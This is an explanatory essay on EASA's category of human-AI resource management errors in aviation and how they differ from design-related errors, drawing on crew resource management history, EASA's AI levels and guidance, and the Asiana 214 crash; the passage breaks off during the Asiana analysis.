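# Human-AI resource management errors in aviation and how they differ from design-related errors

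## Background: crews, AI assistants and the rules they work under

Human-AI resource management (HAIRM) errors are operational errors that arise from how people and an AI system divide, coordinate and check their work. The term comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the EU. EASA distinguishes them from design-related errors, in which a feature of the system, such as a confusing display or an awkward input, leads the user into error. Misreading a cluttered screen is a design-related error, whereas missing a fuel check because the pilot and the AI assistant each left it to the other is a HAIRM error, even if the screen is clear.

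The idea that sharing work can itself cause accidents is older than AI. Aviation learned it from human crews.

### How people share the work

On an airliner with two pilots, the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring works the radio, reads the checklists and watches both the instruments and the pilot flying. The captain and first officer commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next, and the captain keeps final authority in either role. Much of the protection against error comes from small routines. When a controller clears the aircraft to a new altitude, the pilot monitoring typically reads the instruction back over the radio, the pilot flying sets the altitude on the autopilot panel and calls it out, and the pilot monitoring checks the display and confirms it. This confirmation is a cross-check, in which one team member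 verifies another's action or information.

Air traffic controllers who handle cruising traffic often work in pairs too. The executive controller talks to the pilots in a block of airspace, called a sector, and keeps their aircraft apart. The planning controller sits alongside, agrees with the controllers of neighbouring sectors where and at what height each flight will cross the boundary, and looks further ahead for conflicts. In quiet periods one person may do both jobs. Pilots read instructions back, so the controller can catch a misheard one if they are listening for it.

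In maintenance, a mechanic signs for each task, and an authorised engineer then certifies that the aircraft may return to service. For critical tasks, where a mistake could endanger the flight, EU rules also require a method of catching errors, commonly an inspection by someone who did not do the work.

### Where crew resource management came from

On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people on board, felt an abnormal jolt as the landing gear came down on approach to Portland, Oregon. The captain held the aircraft near the airport for about an hour while the crew worked on the gear problem and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. The first officer and the flight engineer both knew that fuel was running low and mentioned it, but neither pressed the point hard enough to change the plan. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing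 ten people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond to what the crew told him about it. It added that the other two crew members had either not grasped how serious the fuel state was or not got their concern across. The fuel gauges were not misleading. The crew had the information in the cockpit but failed to work together to use it.

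NASA researchers had been reaching similar conclusions through other work. In a simulator study published in 1979, H. P. Ruffell Smith had Boeing 747 crews fly a full trip with a developing technical problem, and found that their performance depended heavily on how well they used the people and information they had. In June of that year, NASA held a workshop with the airlines titled *Resource Management on the Flightdeck*. Speakers attributed many accidents more to poor communication, decision-making and leadership than to a lack of flying skill. United began a training programme based on these ideas in 1981. The practice was first called cockpit resource management, and became crew resource management (CRM) as it expanded to include cabin crew and others outside the cockpit. CRM refers both to a crew's use of all available people, equipment and procedures to work safely and to the training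 for it. EASA's term "human-AI resource management" extends the idea to teams that include an AI system.

### Words for error

Most aviation writing on error uses terms from the psychologist James Reason, who published *Human Error* in 1990. Reason classified errors by whether the failure was in carrying out an action, remembering it or planning it.

A slip is a correct intention carried out wrongly, as when a pilot means to change the heading but turns the speed knob. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a pilot distracted by a radio call forgets to reset the altimeter during the descent. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. For example, a crew might choose a runway they believe is long enough because they used figures for a dry surface when the runway was wet.

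Research on automation also distinguishes between errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is a failure to do something that was needed, for instance because the system gave no prompt. A crew makes this error if a fuel leak triggers no alert and the crew, used to waiting for alerts, does not compare the gauges with the flight plan. An error of commission is doing something wrong, for instance following incorrect advice from the system. A crew makes this error if it flies towards a diversion airport that the planning software recommends, although its briefing papers include a notice that the airport's runway is closed.

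The two sets of terms overlap. Forgetting to check the fuel is a lapse and deciding that the check is unnecessary is a mistake, but both are errors of omission. Reason's terms describe what went on in the person's head, while omission and commission describe what the person did or failed to do.

### The rule on crew error: CS 25.1302

CS 25.1302, a paragraph in EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, has addressed crew error since 2007. It requires the manufacturer to show that trained pilots can do their tasks safely with the equipment they use from their seats. Controls and information must be clear, within reach and usable at the speed the task demands. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and the crew must be able to intervene.

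Its last sub-paragraph requires the equipment, as far as practicable, to enable the crew to manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. A designer can meet this requirement by helping the crew notice an error and recover from it, making its effects obvious, discouraging it with a switch guard or a request for confirmation, or building the system so that the error does no serious harm. The requirement assumes a crew acting in good faith, so it does not cover sabotage. It also excludes errors of skill in flying the aeroplane by hand.

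CS 25.1302 is thus based on the premise that competent people make errors, and it makes the designer share responsibility for the consequences. But it covers only pilots' interaction with cockpit equipment, not controllers' workstations or maintenance tools, and its drafters were not thinking of equipment that takes part in the crew's decisions. EASA's AI guidance goes further, with separate objectives for design-related errors (HF-26) and human-AI resource management (HAIRM) errors (HF-27).

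### EASA's AI levels

How much coordination is needed depends on what the AI is allowed to do. In its Concept Paper Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA classifies AI-based systems by the function they perform and the authority left to the end user (the pilot, controller or engineer who works with the system in operation). An AI-based system is the whole product, including its conventional parts and interface. The scale builds on a model that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which separates acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The concept paper's scale starts at Level 1A, but in a paper for the Asia-Pacific civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for AI that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision.

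When a passenger has a suspected heart attack over the ocean and the flight must divert, someone has to choose an airport by weighing distance, weather, runway length, fuel and the nearest hospital.

| Level | Choosing the diversion airport | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | In the background, a model sorts incoming weather and runway reports. The pilots never deal with it. | No direct interaction |
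| 1A: human augmentation | A display shows the airports within range and the weather predicted for the time of arrival. | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | The system proposes three airports. The pilots choose one. | Full |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | At the pilots' direction the system selects an airport, loads the route and starts the turn. The pilots can check every decision and stop every action. | Full |
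| 2B: human-AI collaboration | The system selects the airport and flies the new route while the pilots deal with the cabin and the radio. They follow its progress and can stop any action. | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | The system diverts the aircraft. A person, perhaps on the ground, can override it after an alert. | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | The system diverts the aircraft and nobody is in a position to override it. | None |

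At Level 1B the crew makes the decision, while at Level 2A the system does. In EASA's example of 2A, an automatic landing, the system decides whether to continue or abandon the approach at decision height, the point where that choice must be made, and the pilot can overrule it. EASA calls work at Level 2 human-AI teaming.

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. At level 2A, the user can cross-check every decision the system makes. The definition of level 2B does not include that ability. The user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions in "relative independence", and EASA expects the two to maintain shared situation awareness, a common understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. The end user remains accountable for the operation at both levels, so a 2B pilot answers for decisions they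 may not have checked. This makes it important how the pilot and the system divide their work.

EASA asks the applicant, the company seeking approval, to describe how the system will operate. The description must include the task allocation pattern, which states how tasks are divided between the end user and the system in a given situation. It should also cover degraded modes, in which the system is not performing as expected.

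An AI level is fixed for the life of the design and reflects the most the system can do, so a 2B system is still 2B when it is only displaying weather. The scale covers only systems that contain a machine-learning model. Garmin's Autoland, which US authorities first certified in 2020, can pick an airport and land a small aircraft after its pilot collapses. Its functions resemble those at the top of the table, but it has no AI level because it relies on conventional software.

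### Where the rules stand in December 2026

EASA has no binding rule on HAIRM errors yet, only guidance and proposed rules. It published Issue 02 of its concept paper on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, and presents it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. The paper can still affect real projects. In its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying its earlier concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements an authority writes for a novel design.

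Issue 02 also restricts what EASA will accept at first. The model must be frozen at approval and cannot learn in service. Aviation grades airborne software and hardware by the harm a failure could do, from level A for catastrophic effects downwards. For now, EASA will not accept machine-learning parts that include items at levels A or B, even where the model learned from labelled examples. Models trained on unlabelled data are limited to level D.

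The first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. It covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them, and includes standards on human factors. Comments closed in March 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final decision for 2027 and names Issue 02 as the basis of the work.

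On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

A second proposed amendment is due to add the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, reported that it would come in 2026, and EASA's safety plan had tentatively scheduled it for the first quarter. But the agency's public list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, still had no second AI proposal at the end of May, and on 10 September Ryan described it as still to come. Whether it has been published since then is unconfirmed. The safety plan also lists a separate task on "smart cockpits" as on hold.

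### What is in use and what is still a prototype

AI in aviation is most advanced in planning and prediction, which do not involve directly controlling aircraft. In 2021, Alaska Airlines in the United States began using Flyways, a machine-learning tool that proposes route changes for the airline's dispatchers to accept or reject. In Europe, Corry (2026) reports in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* that organisations including the Austrian air navigation provider Austro Control described moving AI from simulation into live airport and airspace operations. Tools shown at the November meeting forecast delays and balanced traffic against airspace capacity. The meeting also included demonstrations of digital assistants for controllers and of software that transcribes speech to catch readback errors. Corry does not distinguish the tools already in service from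 the demonstrations, so this account is better evidence of the general trend than of whether any particular tool is in use.

Cockpit assistants are at an earlier stage. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026. It helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify uncertainties, which is close to the diversion task above. Kairós insists that the pilot remains the decision-maker, and on that description the system would be Level 1. The worked examples in Issue 02 include a visual landing guidance system developed with Daedalean, an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing, and Proxima, an AI teammate for pilots that exists only as a "virtual use case".

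No Level 2 system is known to be in routine airline service, so there is little direct evidence about HAIRM errors. Most of what researchers know about working with machines in cockpits and control rooms comes from autopilots, flight management computers and alerting systems that follow fixed rules, or from prototypes in simulators.

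## What counts as a human-AI resource management error

EASA had no accident record from which to derive a new class of error, so it reasoned by analogy with human teams. Section C.4.4.1.2 of Issue 02, on "operation-related errors", begins with safeguards that these teams already use, such as paired controllers and maintenance sign-off, and then quotes a definition of CRM. EASA writes that "there is a need to define the notion of human-AI resource management", because AI is likely to bring its own problems in communication, situation awareness, problem-solving, decision-making and teamwork.

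EASA does not define human-AI resource management (HAIRM) errors, so the reader has to infer the meaning from six examples. EASA gives these with Objective HF-27, under which the applicant should design the system to minimise the likelihood of "HAIRM-related errors". In each example, something goes wrong between the members of the team: in who does a task, who checks it, what each member knows or who decides. Each member may still be working as intended individually.

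The table applies the six examples to the diversion with a sick passenger on board.

| Example | Explanation in Issue 02 | What it could look like in the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to respect the task allocation pattern | The user departs from the stated division of tasks, and misunderstandings follow about who is doing what. | The pilot retunes the radio, a task the pattern gives to the system, and the system tunes it back. |
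| Teamwork breakdown | The team does not work properly, for instance because of poor communication, lack of trust or poorly defined tasks. | After several false alarms the pilots stop consulting the assistant and plan the diversion without it. |
| Incomplete or incorrect cross-checking | Procedures need review when an AI replaces a person, so that they work at least as well as with two people. | The system loads the new route and nobody compares it with the controller's clearance. |
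| Communication issues | Errors result from the exchange between user and system. | The pilot rules out Shannon aloud, and the speech recogniser catches only the airport's name. |
| Mismatch between situation awareness and situation representation | The system's internal picture does not match the user's understanding. | The pilots know that the passenger needs a cardiac unit, while the system is still looking for the nearest runway. |
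| Decision-making authority issues | At Level 2B the system can argue for the outcome it prefers. | The system argues for one airport, the captain prefers another, and the crew loses minutes working out whether it may overrule the system. |

EASA's first example covers only an end user who fails to respect the pattern. If the system took over a task that belonged to the pilot, EASA would presumably treat that as a system fault. The list also mixes events, such as a skipped check, with conditions that can last an hour before they do harm, such as differing pictures of the situation. One incident will therefore often fit several entries.

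### Is teamwork breakdown a form of its own?

Teamwork breakdown is the hardest of the six entries to define, because EASA explains it mostly by causes that belong to other entries. One of these causes, poor communication, already has its own entry. Another, a badly defined task allocation pattern, is a different fault from a breached one, but in both cases a pilot would find that two members do the same task or that neither does it.

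The remedy does not distinguish this type of error either. EASA refers designers to the guidance under HF-25, which it summarizes as understanding the team roles and the effect on the user before introducing the system. But HF-25 is about switching between voice, display and gesture. The reference is probably left over from an earlier numbering, and the summarized advice reads more like the guidance on design-related errors.

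The remaining entry is lack of trust, which usually shows up through one of the other entries, as when a pilot who distrusts the system takes back a task that the allocation pattern gave to it. But the other five entries miss one case. Suppose false alarms have taught the pilots to ignore the assistant, and the pattern allows them to plan a diversion alone. They follow the pattern, complete the required checks, mishear nothing and have no dispute about authority, but they never ask the assistant, the only member of the team with information on which airport is close to a cardiac unit. This could be classed as a mismatch of views, since the system has information the pilots lack, but the mismatch arises because they stopped asking. The crew of United 173 likewise left information in the cockpit unused.

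So "teamwork breakdown" works best as a heading for the other five categories and for one case they don't cover, the neglected teammate, which would benefit from its own name. An investigator who treated "teamwork breakdown" as a sixth category could put nearly every incident in it and would learn little from the total.

Even the leftover case requires an account of trust. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) criticises the EU's AI Act for discussing "trustworthy" AI without analysing what it means for a person to trust a system. To count errors, it might be enough to define trust by behaviour, as whether the crew consult the system when they have good reason to.

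### Telling them apart from their neighbours

Suppose an aircraft is heading for an airport whose only runway is closed. We cannot tell from this outcome alone what kind of error caused it.

If the system chose the airport because its model handles closure notices badly, the error is in the AI system. EASA covers such errors under learning assurance, the part of the concept paper that deals with training data and the training and testing of models. If the notice was available but three menus deep, the pilots' oversight is design-related. If the notice was easy to find and the task allocation pattern assigned the pilot to read it, but the pilot believed the system had done so, this is a HAIRM error. EASA describes the same situation when it discusses errors of omission. These errors can also occur together. If the model misses the closure and the pilots miss the check that would have caught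 it, fixing one error leaves the other in place.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself, is more a cause of errors than a type of error. A pilot who skips a required check out of automation bias, because the system is usually right, commits a HAIRM error. Another pilot with the same bias might read the closure notice but decide that the system must have later information. That pilot did the required check, so the error was in judgement, not in the division of work. EASA's phrase "incorrect cross-checking process" might cover this case, although EASA's explanation of it is about procedures. Automation bias can also occur with a plain tool, where there is no shared task to mismanage.

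EASA expects errors of commission, in which the user trusts an output without evaluating it, to become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and then 2B. A slide by Waller shows that EASA has also moved its guidance on such over-reliance from ethics to human factors, next to its guidance on errors.

In mode confusion, the user is wrong about the state the automation is in. This is a known problem with conventional autopilots, where a pilot might enter a descent angle while the autopilot is set to interpret the number as a vertical speed. In the diversion, the pilot might think the assistant is only proposing a route when it is already flying it.

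An autopilot's mode determines how the aircraft will fly. But a Level 2B system can reallocate tasks during the flight, so its mode may also determine who does what. In that case, a pilot who mistakes the mode also mistakes the division of tasks. Design-related and resource management errors overlap here, and only the cause can distinguish them. If the display hid the change, that suggests a design-related error. If the display was clear but the crew had no routine for announcing and confirming a change of roles, the error belongs under HF-27.

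The older categories of slips, lapses and mistakes still apply. EASA expects slips to matter more at Level 2 because users will have more outputs to acknowledge and more actions to approve. A pilot who absent-mindedly taps "approve" has made a slip in Reason's terms and has also failed to cross-check. Calling this a HAIRM error makes clear that the team was relying on that tap as a check.

### The analogy with crew resource management

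Roughly, the term rests on the argument that a crew is a set of resources somebody has to manage and the AI-based system is one of them, so the skills aviation developed for managing crews also apply to it.

The field's definition of CRM treats a crew as a set of resources and already includes equipment, so calling the AI a resource is true but not very informative. An autopilot is a resource too. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026), a review of the training and its future, says automation management entered CRM in the early 1990s. If the AI is a resource only in the same sense as an autopilot, ordinary CRM covers it and there is no need for a new term.

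The conclusion is useful only if the AI is a resource in the way a first officer is, able to report information, process replies and take on tasks. How well an AI fits this description depends on its level. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) quotes EASA's distinction between Levels 2A and 2B. At Level 2A, the system follows a predefined task allocation pattern, and communication is "not a paramount capability". At Level 2B, the human and the AI pursue a shared goal and can adjust their strategy and task allocation in real time. The comparison with a first officer is therefore strongest at Level 2B, but airlines have no routine experience with such systems.

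It also inherits a weakness from CRM. According to Pollitt and colleagues, two large reviews, not limited to aviation, found that trainees appreciate the training and report better attitudes and behaviour, but neither could determine whether it made organisations safer. Such an effect may be hard to measure, but there is no established safety gain to carry over from human crews to mixed ones.

### NASA's case for an automated teammate

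The case for extending CRM to machines predates EASA's term. In 2018, Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and San José State University argued in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* that automation was changing from a set of tools into agents that can suggest courses of action and monitor the people they work with. It was still brittle, and could fail badly outside the conditions its designers had planned for. The researchers compared this with the problem aviation had faced forty years earlier of how to make full use of every member of the team.

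They relied on two mechanisms, bi-directional communication and working agreements. Bi-directional communication allows the pilot to inform and question the system as well as listen to it. In their example of a medical diversion, the pilot may know more than the system about the hospitals near an airport and needs a way to pass that on. Working agreements, like standard operating procedures between pilots, state in advance who is responsible for what and under which conditions. For example, the system might follow a route on its own until it detects a possible hazard, then ask the pilot whether to proceed.

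With these in hand, Shively and colleagues went through the skills that CRM courses teach and looked for a counterpart to each:

- **Decision-making.** The system should be able to evaluate a plan that the pilot proposes, give reasons for its own and compare options. Automation at the time typically could do none of this. They imagined a "scratch pad" where the pilot enters a plan and the system returns the predicted fuel use, arrival time and risk.
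- **Assertiveness.** The working agreement sets out when the system should speak up. It needs a threshold, or the system will propose a new route every time the wind shifts.
- **Backup behaviour.** One member takes on work when another is overloaded. If the system senses the overload and steps in by itself, it has to tell the pilot so at the worst possible moment for another message. One way round this is to let the pilot start the handover, by voice or with a button.

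The human remains in command and responsible for the team "for the foreseeable future". But Shively and colleagues accepted that the system might have authority to take control from an incapacitated pilot or, in extreme cases, from one who had left the flight plan without a plausible explanation.

The paper supports these claims with argument rather than experiment, and it identifies several points that need research. A later project built a small part of the idea. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes a software agent for urban air mobility, the planned use of small aircraft in and around cities. The agent reasons with rules and waits for an acknowledgement to confirm that the other crew member has its message. The design also includes a pilot in command who listens to the others and has the final say. Programmers can therefore write at least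 some CRM skills into a machine, but this doesn't establish whether the crew then makes fewer errors.

### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Critics can object that such counterparts copy crew behaviour without what makes it work, because a machine has nothing at stake and cannot be held accountable for its actions. First officers have reasons to speak up and check properly, since they could lose their licence over a bad decision or die in the crash.

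An AI system also lacks the training that pilots share. Two pilots who have never met can fly together the same morning because, as Shively and colleagues note, they learned the same procedures and know roughly what skill to expect of each other. A machine-learning model gets its skill from data, and *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues that no amount of theoretical training will enable pilots to follow its reasoning unless the system also explains itself. A more capable model may be just as hard to follow.

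*Strategic Human Resource Management, Training and Design for Future Flight Operations* reports that non-verbal communication reinforces a significant portion of what flight crew tell each other. A machine may not give or detect these non-verbal cues.

Describing AI systems as teammates could even do some harm. EASA warns in its guidance on spoken language that "human-like" interaction can give users mistaken expectations of what the system can do. Smith (2025), in *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, concentrated instead on decision support tools, which raise alerts, help diagnose faults and recommend plans. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* proposes a "humans-as-handlers" approach and considers trust between people and animals alongside trust in machines. This comparison has some merit, because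 a dog handler works closely with the dog, learns its habits and limits, and remains responsible for what it does.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that CRM does not depend on anyone's inner life. Early courses focused on personality and leadership style, and Shively and colleagues recount that the resulting change in attitudes was hard to measure and hard to bring onto the flight deck. Over about two decades, the emphasis shifted to behaviour that an instructor can observe. A readback exposes a misheard altitude if the listener repeats what they heard, whatever their motives. Accountability is also unequal in human crews, where the captain has the final authority but still benefits from a junior colleague's advice. One of the original problems disappears because a machine is not afraid of the captain. But the captain may still not listen, and Shively and colleagues ask how a machine would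 manage the equivalent of a "touch on the shoulder".

The reply seems right for skills that consist of a fixed exchange, such as readbacks, briefings and agreed handovers. It is less convincing for skills that depend on reading the other person, as when a captain notices that the first officer has gone quiet. The analogy with human crews is therefore a good guide to where to look for HAIRM errors, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting training that helps human crews to help mixed ones. A list drawn from human crews may also miss errors that only a machine makes possible, such as those caused when a software update abruptly changes how a system behaves.

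The dispute matters most for proposals to fly airliners with one pilot. In *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) describe human-AI teaming as the defining paradigm for such flights and say it challenges aviation's assumptions about cockpit redundancy. If the AI is only partly a teammate, it doesn't fully replace the second pilot. Pollitt and colleagues observe that the pressure for smaller crews has eased somewhat, but they expect the industry to keep considering the issue.

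### What became of the term

EASA's later work keeps the idea behind HAIRM, but it is unconfirmed whether it keeps the name. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone regulation blog 120magl, describes the human factors part of NPA 2025-07. According to the post, specification DS.AI.170 calls for shared situational awareness between people and AI, dynamic task allocation and error management. HF-27 covers much of the same material, though the post's description does not use the acronym HAIRM.

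Another blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03. These include guidance on "human-centred design" and use "human-AI teaming" only for Level 2B, whereas Issue 02 used the phrase for all of Level 2. It would be odd if EASA also limited HAIRM errors to Level 2B, because a pilot and a Level 2A system can also leave the same task to each other.

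EASA did not use the term when it told the Asia-Pacific authorities about its approach in September 2026. It wrote about a workable human role, with training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It also warned that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

Hardly anyone outside EASA seems to have adopted the term. Shively and colleagues used their own label, CRM-A. Pollitt and colleagues, writing two years after Issue 02, cite a call by Takacs and colleagues for an "AI-CRM framework" that would treat AI as a full teammate. Most other authors write about human-AI or human-autonomy teaming, by which they mean the whole working relationship, not just its errors.

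*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* is the closest match in substance, though it adopts EASA's levels without EASA's name for the errors. It suggests that incident reporting systems, such as the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States and ECCAIRS in Europe, would probably need new categories for errors that arise from human-AI teaming. Without such a category, a pilot who reports a fuel check that the crew and the AI each left to the other will have to file it under something else, perhaps fuel management or monitoring, and a researcher searching the database for HAIRM errors will not find it.

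## How these errors differ from design-related errors

The fix for a missed fuel check depends on why it was missed. If the fuel page was hard to read, the manufacturer should redesign it. If nobody was responsible for the check, a better page won't help, and someone has to change how tasks are assigned. EASA puts these faults under separate objectives but gives no rule for deciding which objective covers a particular incident.

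### The two objectives compared

Under both HF-26 and HF-27 in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the applicant should design the system to make the errors less likely. The two objectives differ in their "anticipated means of compliance", which is EASA's advice on how an applicant could meet each one.

Under HF-26, EASA attributes design-related errors to poor design and to a lack of thought for the users, their tasks and their work environment. Its examples include input and reading errors, and a poor scan pattern, in which the pilot checks an instrument too late or not at all. EASA also mentions systems that make the user read a value in one field, remember it and type it into another.

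The development team is responsible for remedying design-related errors. The team should include at least a data scientist, domain experts, ethicists and user experience designers. They should find out what users need, keep the interface simple and its wording consistent, give immediate feedback and check that inputs are valid. They should also test the system with as broad a range of users as possible.

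EASA also expects a human error analysis. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2024) describes a qualitative method in which the analyst lists the errors a crew might make, assesses the effect of each without any protection, identifies what would prevent the error or reduce its effect, and then reassesses the effect with those protections in place. This method suits errors made at a control. But when a pilot and a system each leave a task to the other, nobody touches a control, so an analyst who goes through the cockpit switch by switch could miss the problem.

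HF-27 covers faults in how work is shared, from a breached task allocation to a dispute over authority. EASA wants the applicant to make clear to the user which allocation pattern is in force, with an exhaustive list of who does what. It also wants procedures reviewed when an AI replaces a person. It does not say who should review them, but airlines usually write or adapt their own crews' procedures. User trials should show that the system's picture of the situation matches the user's. EASA offers no remedy for disputes over authority.

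EASA covers training in separate provisions addressed to organisations instead of designers. It asks organisations to adapt their training to AI (ORG-07) and asks those that operate the system to ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of AI (ORG-08).

There is also a third class. In a note under HF-26, EASA assigns errors made by the AI-based system itself to learning assurance.

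| | Design-related errors (HF-26) | HAIRM errors (HF-27) | Errors by the AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The system's design leads the user into error | The user and the system divide, coordinate or check their work badly | The model produces a wrong output |
| Example | A pilot misreads a crowded display | The pilot and the system each leave the fuel check to the other | The model overlooks a runway closure |
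| Main remedies | Simpler interface, feedback, input checks, user testing | Clear and complete task allocation, revised procedures, user trials, training | Better training data, more thorough testing of the model |
| Who can apply them | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, the operator and those who train and license crews | The developer of the model |

The columns overlap more than the table shows. Both objectives rely on trials with users, and telling the user which allocation pattern is active depends partly on display design.

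### A test in two questions

One way to classify an error is to ask what would have happened if either the interface or the division of work had been different:

1. Would the error remain possible with a perfect interface and the same division of work?
2. Would it disappear with the same interface and a different division?

A perfect interface here means clear displays, controls that discourage slips, and equipment that behaves as a trained user would expect. The division of work covers who does each task, who checks it and who decides. The test works best when applied to one act or omission at a time, because most accidents involve several.

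| Still possible with a perfect interface? | Gone with a different division? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Design-related error |
| Yes | Yes | HAIRM error |
| No | Yes | Both, since either change would have prevented it |
| Yes | No | Neither, or two separate causes |

If a pilot types a fuel load of 81 tonnes instead of 18, the error is design-related. A perfect interface would reject a figure larger than the tanks can hold, and the other pilot could make the same slip on the same keypad.

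If the division question allowed a task to be handed entirely to the machine, it would classify every human error as a resource management error, because a pilot who types nothing can't mistype. The new division should therefore still have a person entering the data. But this limit doesn't suit EASA's example of copying a value from one field to another, because the value is already in the system and the pilot has to type it only because the designer didn't automate the transfer. Either a better input field or an automatic transfer would help, so this error belongs to both classes.

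An unread alert could be a design-related error or a HAIRM error. If it appeared in small grey text among routine messages, the error was design-related, because a better display would have prevented it. If the alert was large and clear, but the only person assigned to read it was talking to a controller, the error could happen with any display. Assigning someone else to read alerts during radio calls would prevent it, so it is a HAIRM error, provided that the work was divided between a person and an AI system.

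The clearest example of the difference is a fuel check that the pilot and the system each leave to the other. Even perfect gauges don't help if nobody compares their readings with the flight plan. Assigning the check to either the pilot or the system removes the error without changing the display.

The last row of the table, "neither", can be chosen wrongly when an error belongs to both classes. Suppose an alert was illegible and nobody had the job of reading it. Making the text legible would not have prevented the error on its own, and nor would assigning a reader, who couldn't have made the text out. An investigator who considered each change separately could therefore conclude that the error belongs to neither class. Before choosing "neither", the investigator should ask whether the error would still have been possible with both changes made. If so, the cause probably lies elsewhere, for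 instance in fatigue, poor training or a wrong output from the system.

All these answers are estimates of what would have happened under different conditions. Researchers can vary the display and the division of work separately in a simulator, but an accident investigator has only one sequence of events to work from.

### Asiana 214: the airspeed nobody was controlling

Two cases from conventional automation, Asiana 214 and the Boeing 737 MAX, show how the test works on real events. Neither contains a HAIRM error in EASA's sense, because the systems involved followed fixed rules, but they can still show whether design faults and faults in how work is shared occur separately in practice.

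On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The captain flying was still gaining experience on the 777, and the captain monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the sequence in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. But the autopilot started a climb because the aircraft was below the altitude selected on the autopilot panel. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to maintain a chosen speed, to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.

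None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At 500 feet the speed had just reached the correct 137 knots, but it was falling fast and the engines were still at idle. According to *Operational Factors*, the NTSB investigators' slides for the board, the pilot monitoring called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The Independent reported that the board did not say the autothrottle had failed to perform as designed. This rules out a malfunction, which is the closest equivalent in this case to an error by an AI system itself, and leaves at least three human errors to classify.

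The pilot flying switched off automatic speed control without meaning to. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports a presentation by NTSB investigators William Bramble and Roger Cox, who explained that the pilot expected the autothrottle to resume controlling the speed after he had overridden it. He also expected its "wake-up" feature to guarantee a minimum speed, but it did not work in HOLD mode. Other Asiana pilots had similar gaps in their knowledge, so a different pilot in the same seat could easily have made the same error. The error is design-related because equipment that behaved as pilots expected would have prevented it, although better training might also have done so.

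The next error was that nobody managed the airspeed. The crew thought the autothrottle was controlling it, but in HOLD mode that was their job. This matches EASA's error of omission in task-sharing, except that no AI was involved. Bramble estimated that the pilot monitoring took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed and the pilot flying at least 24. EASA lists a poor scan pattern among design-related errors, but here the pilots' belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed influenced where they looked.

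A clearer sign that the autothrottle was no longer controlling the speed might have corrected that belief. The cockpit displayed the mode change for ten seconds, but the crew was busy. The pilot flying also omitted a callout that the airline's procedures required when he selected flight level change. Bramble said the callout could have drawn attention to the selection.

Dividing the work differently between crew and machine might also have helped. If the wake-up feature had been available in HOLD, the engines would likely have powered up 20 seconds before impact, which "may have prevented the accident", as Cox put it in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*. Either kind of change could have helped, so this error belongs to both classes.

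Resource management errors and design-related errors were closely linked on this flight, because whether the crew or the autothrottle controlled the speed depended on the timing of two switches. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. On this flight, the two switches were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots.

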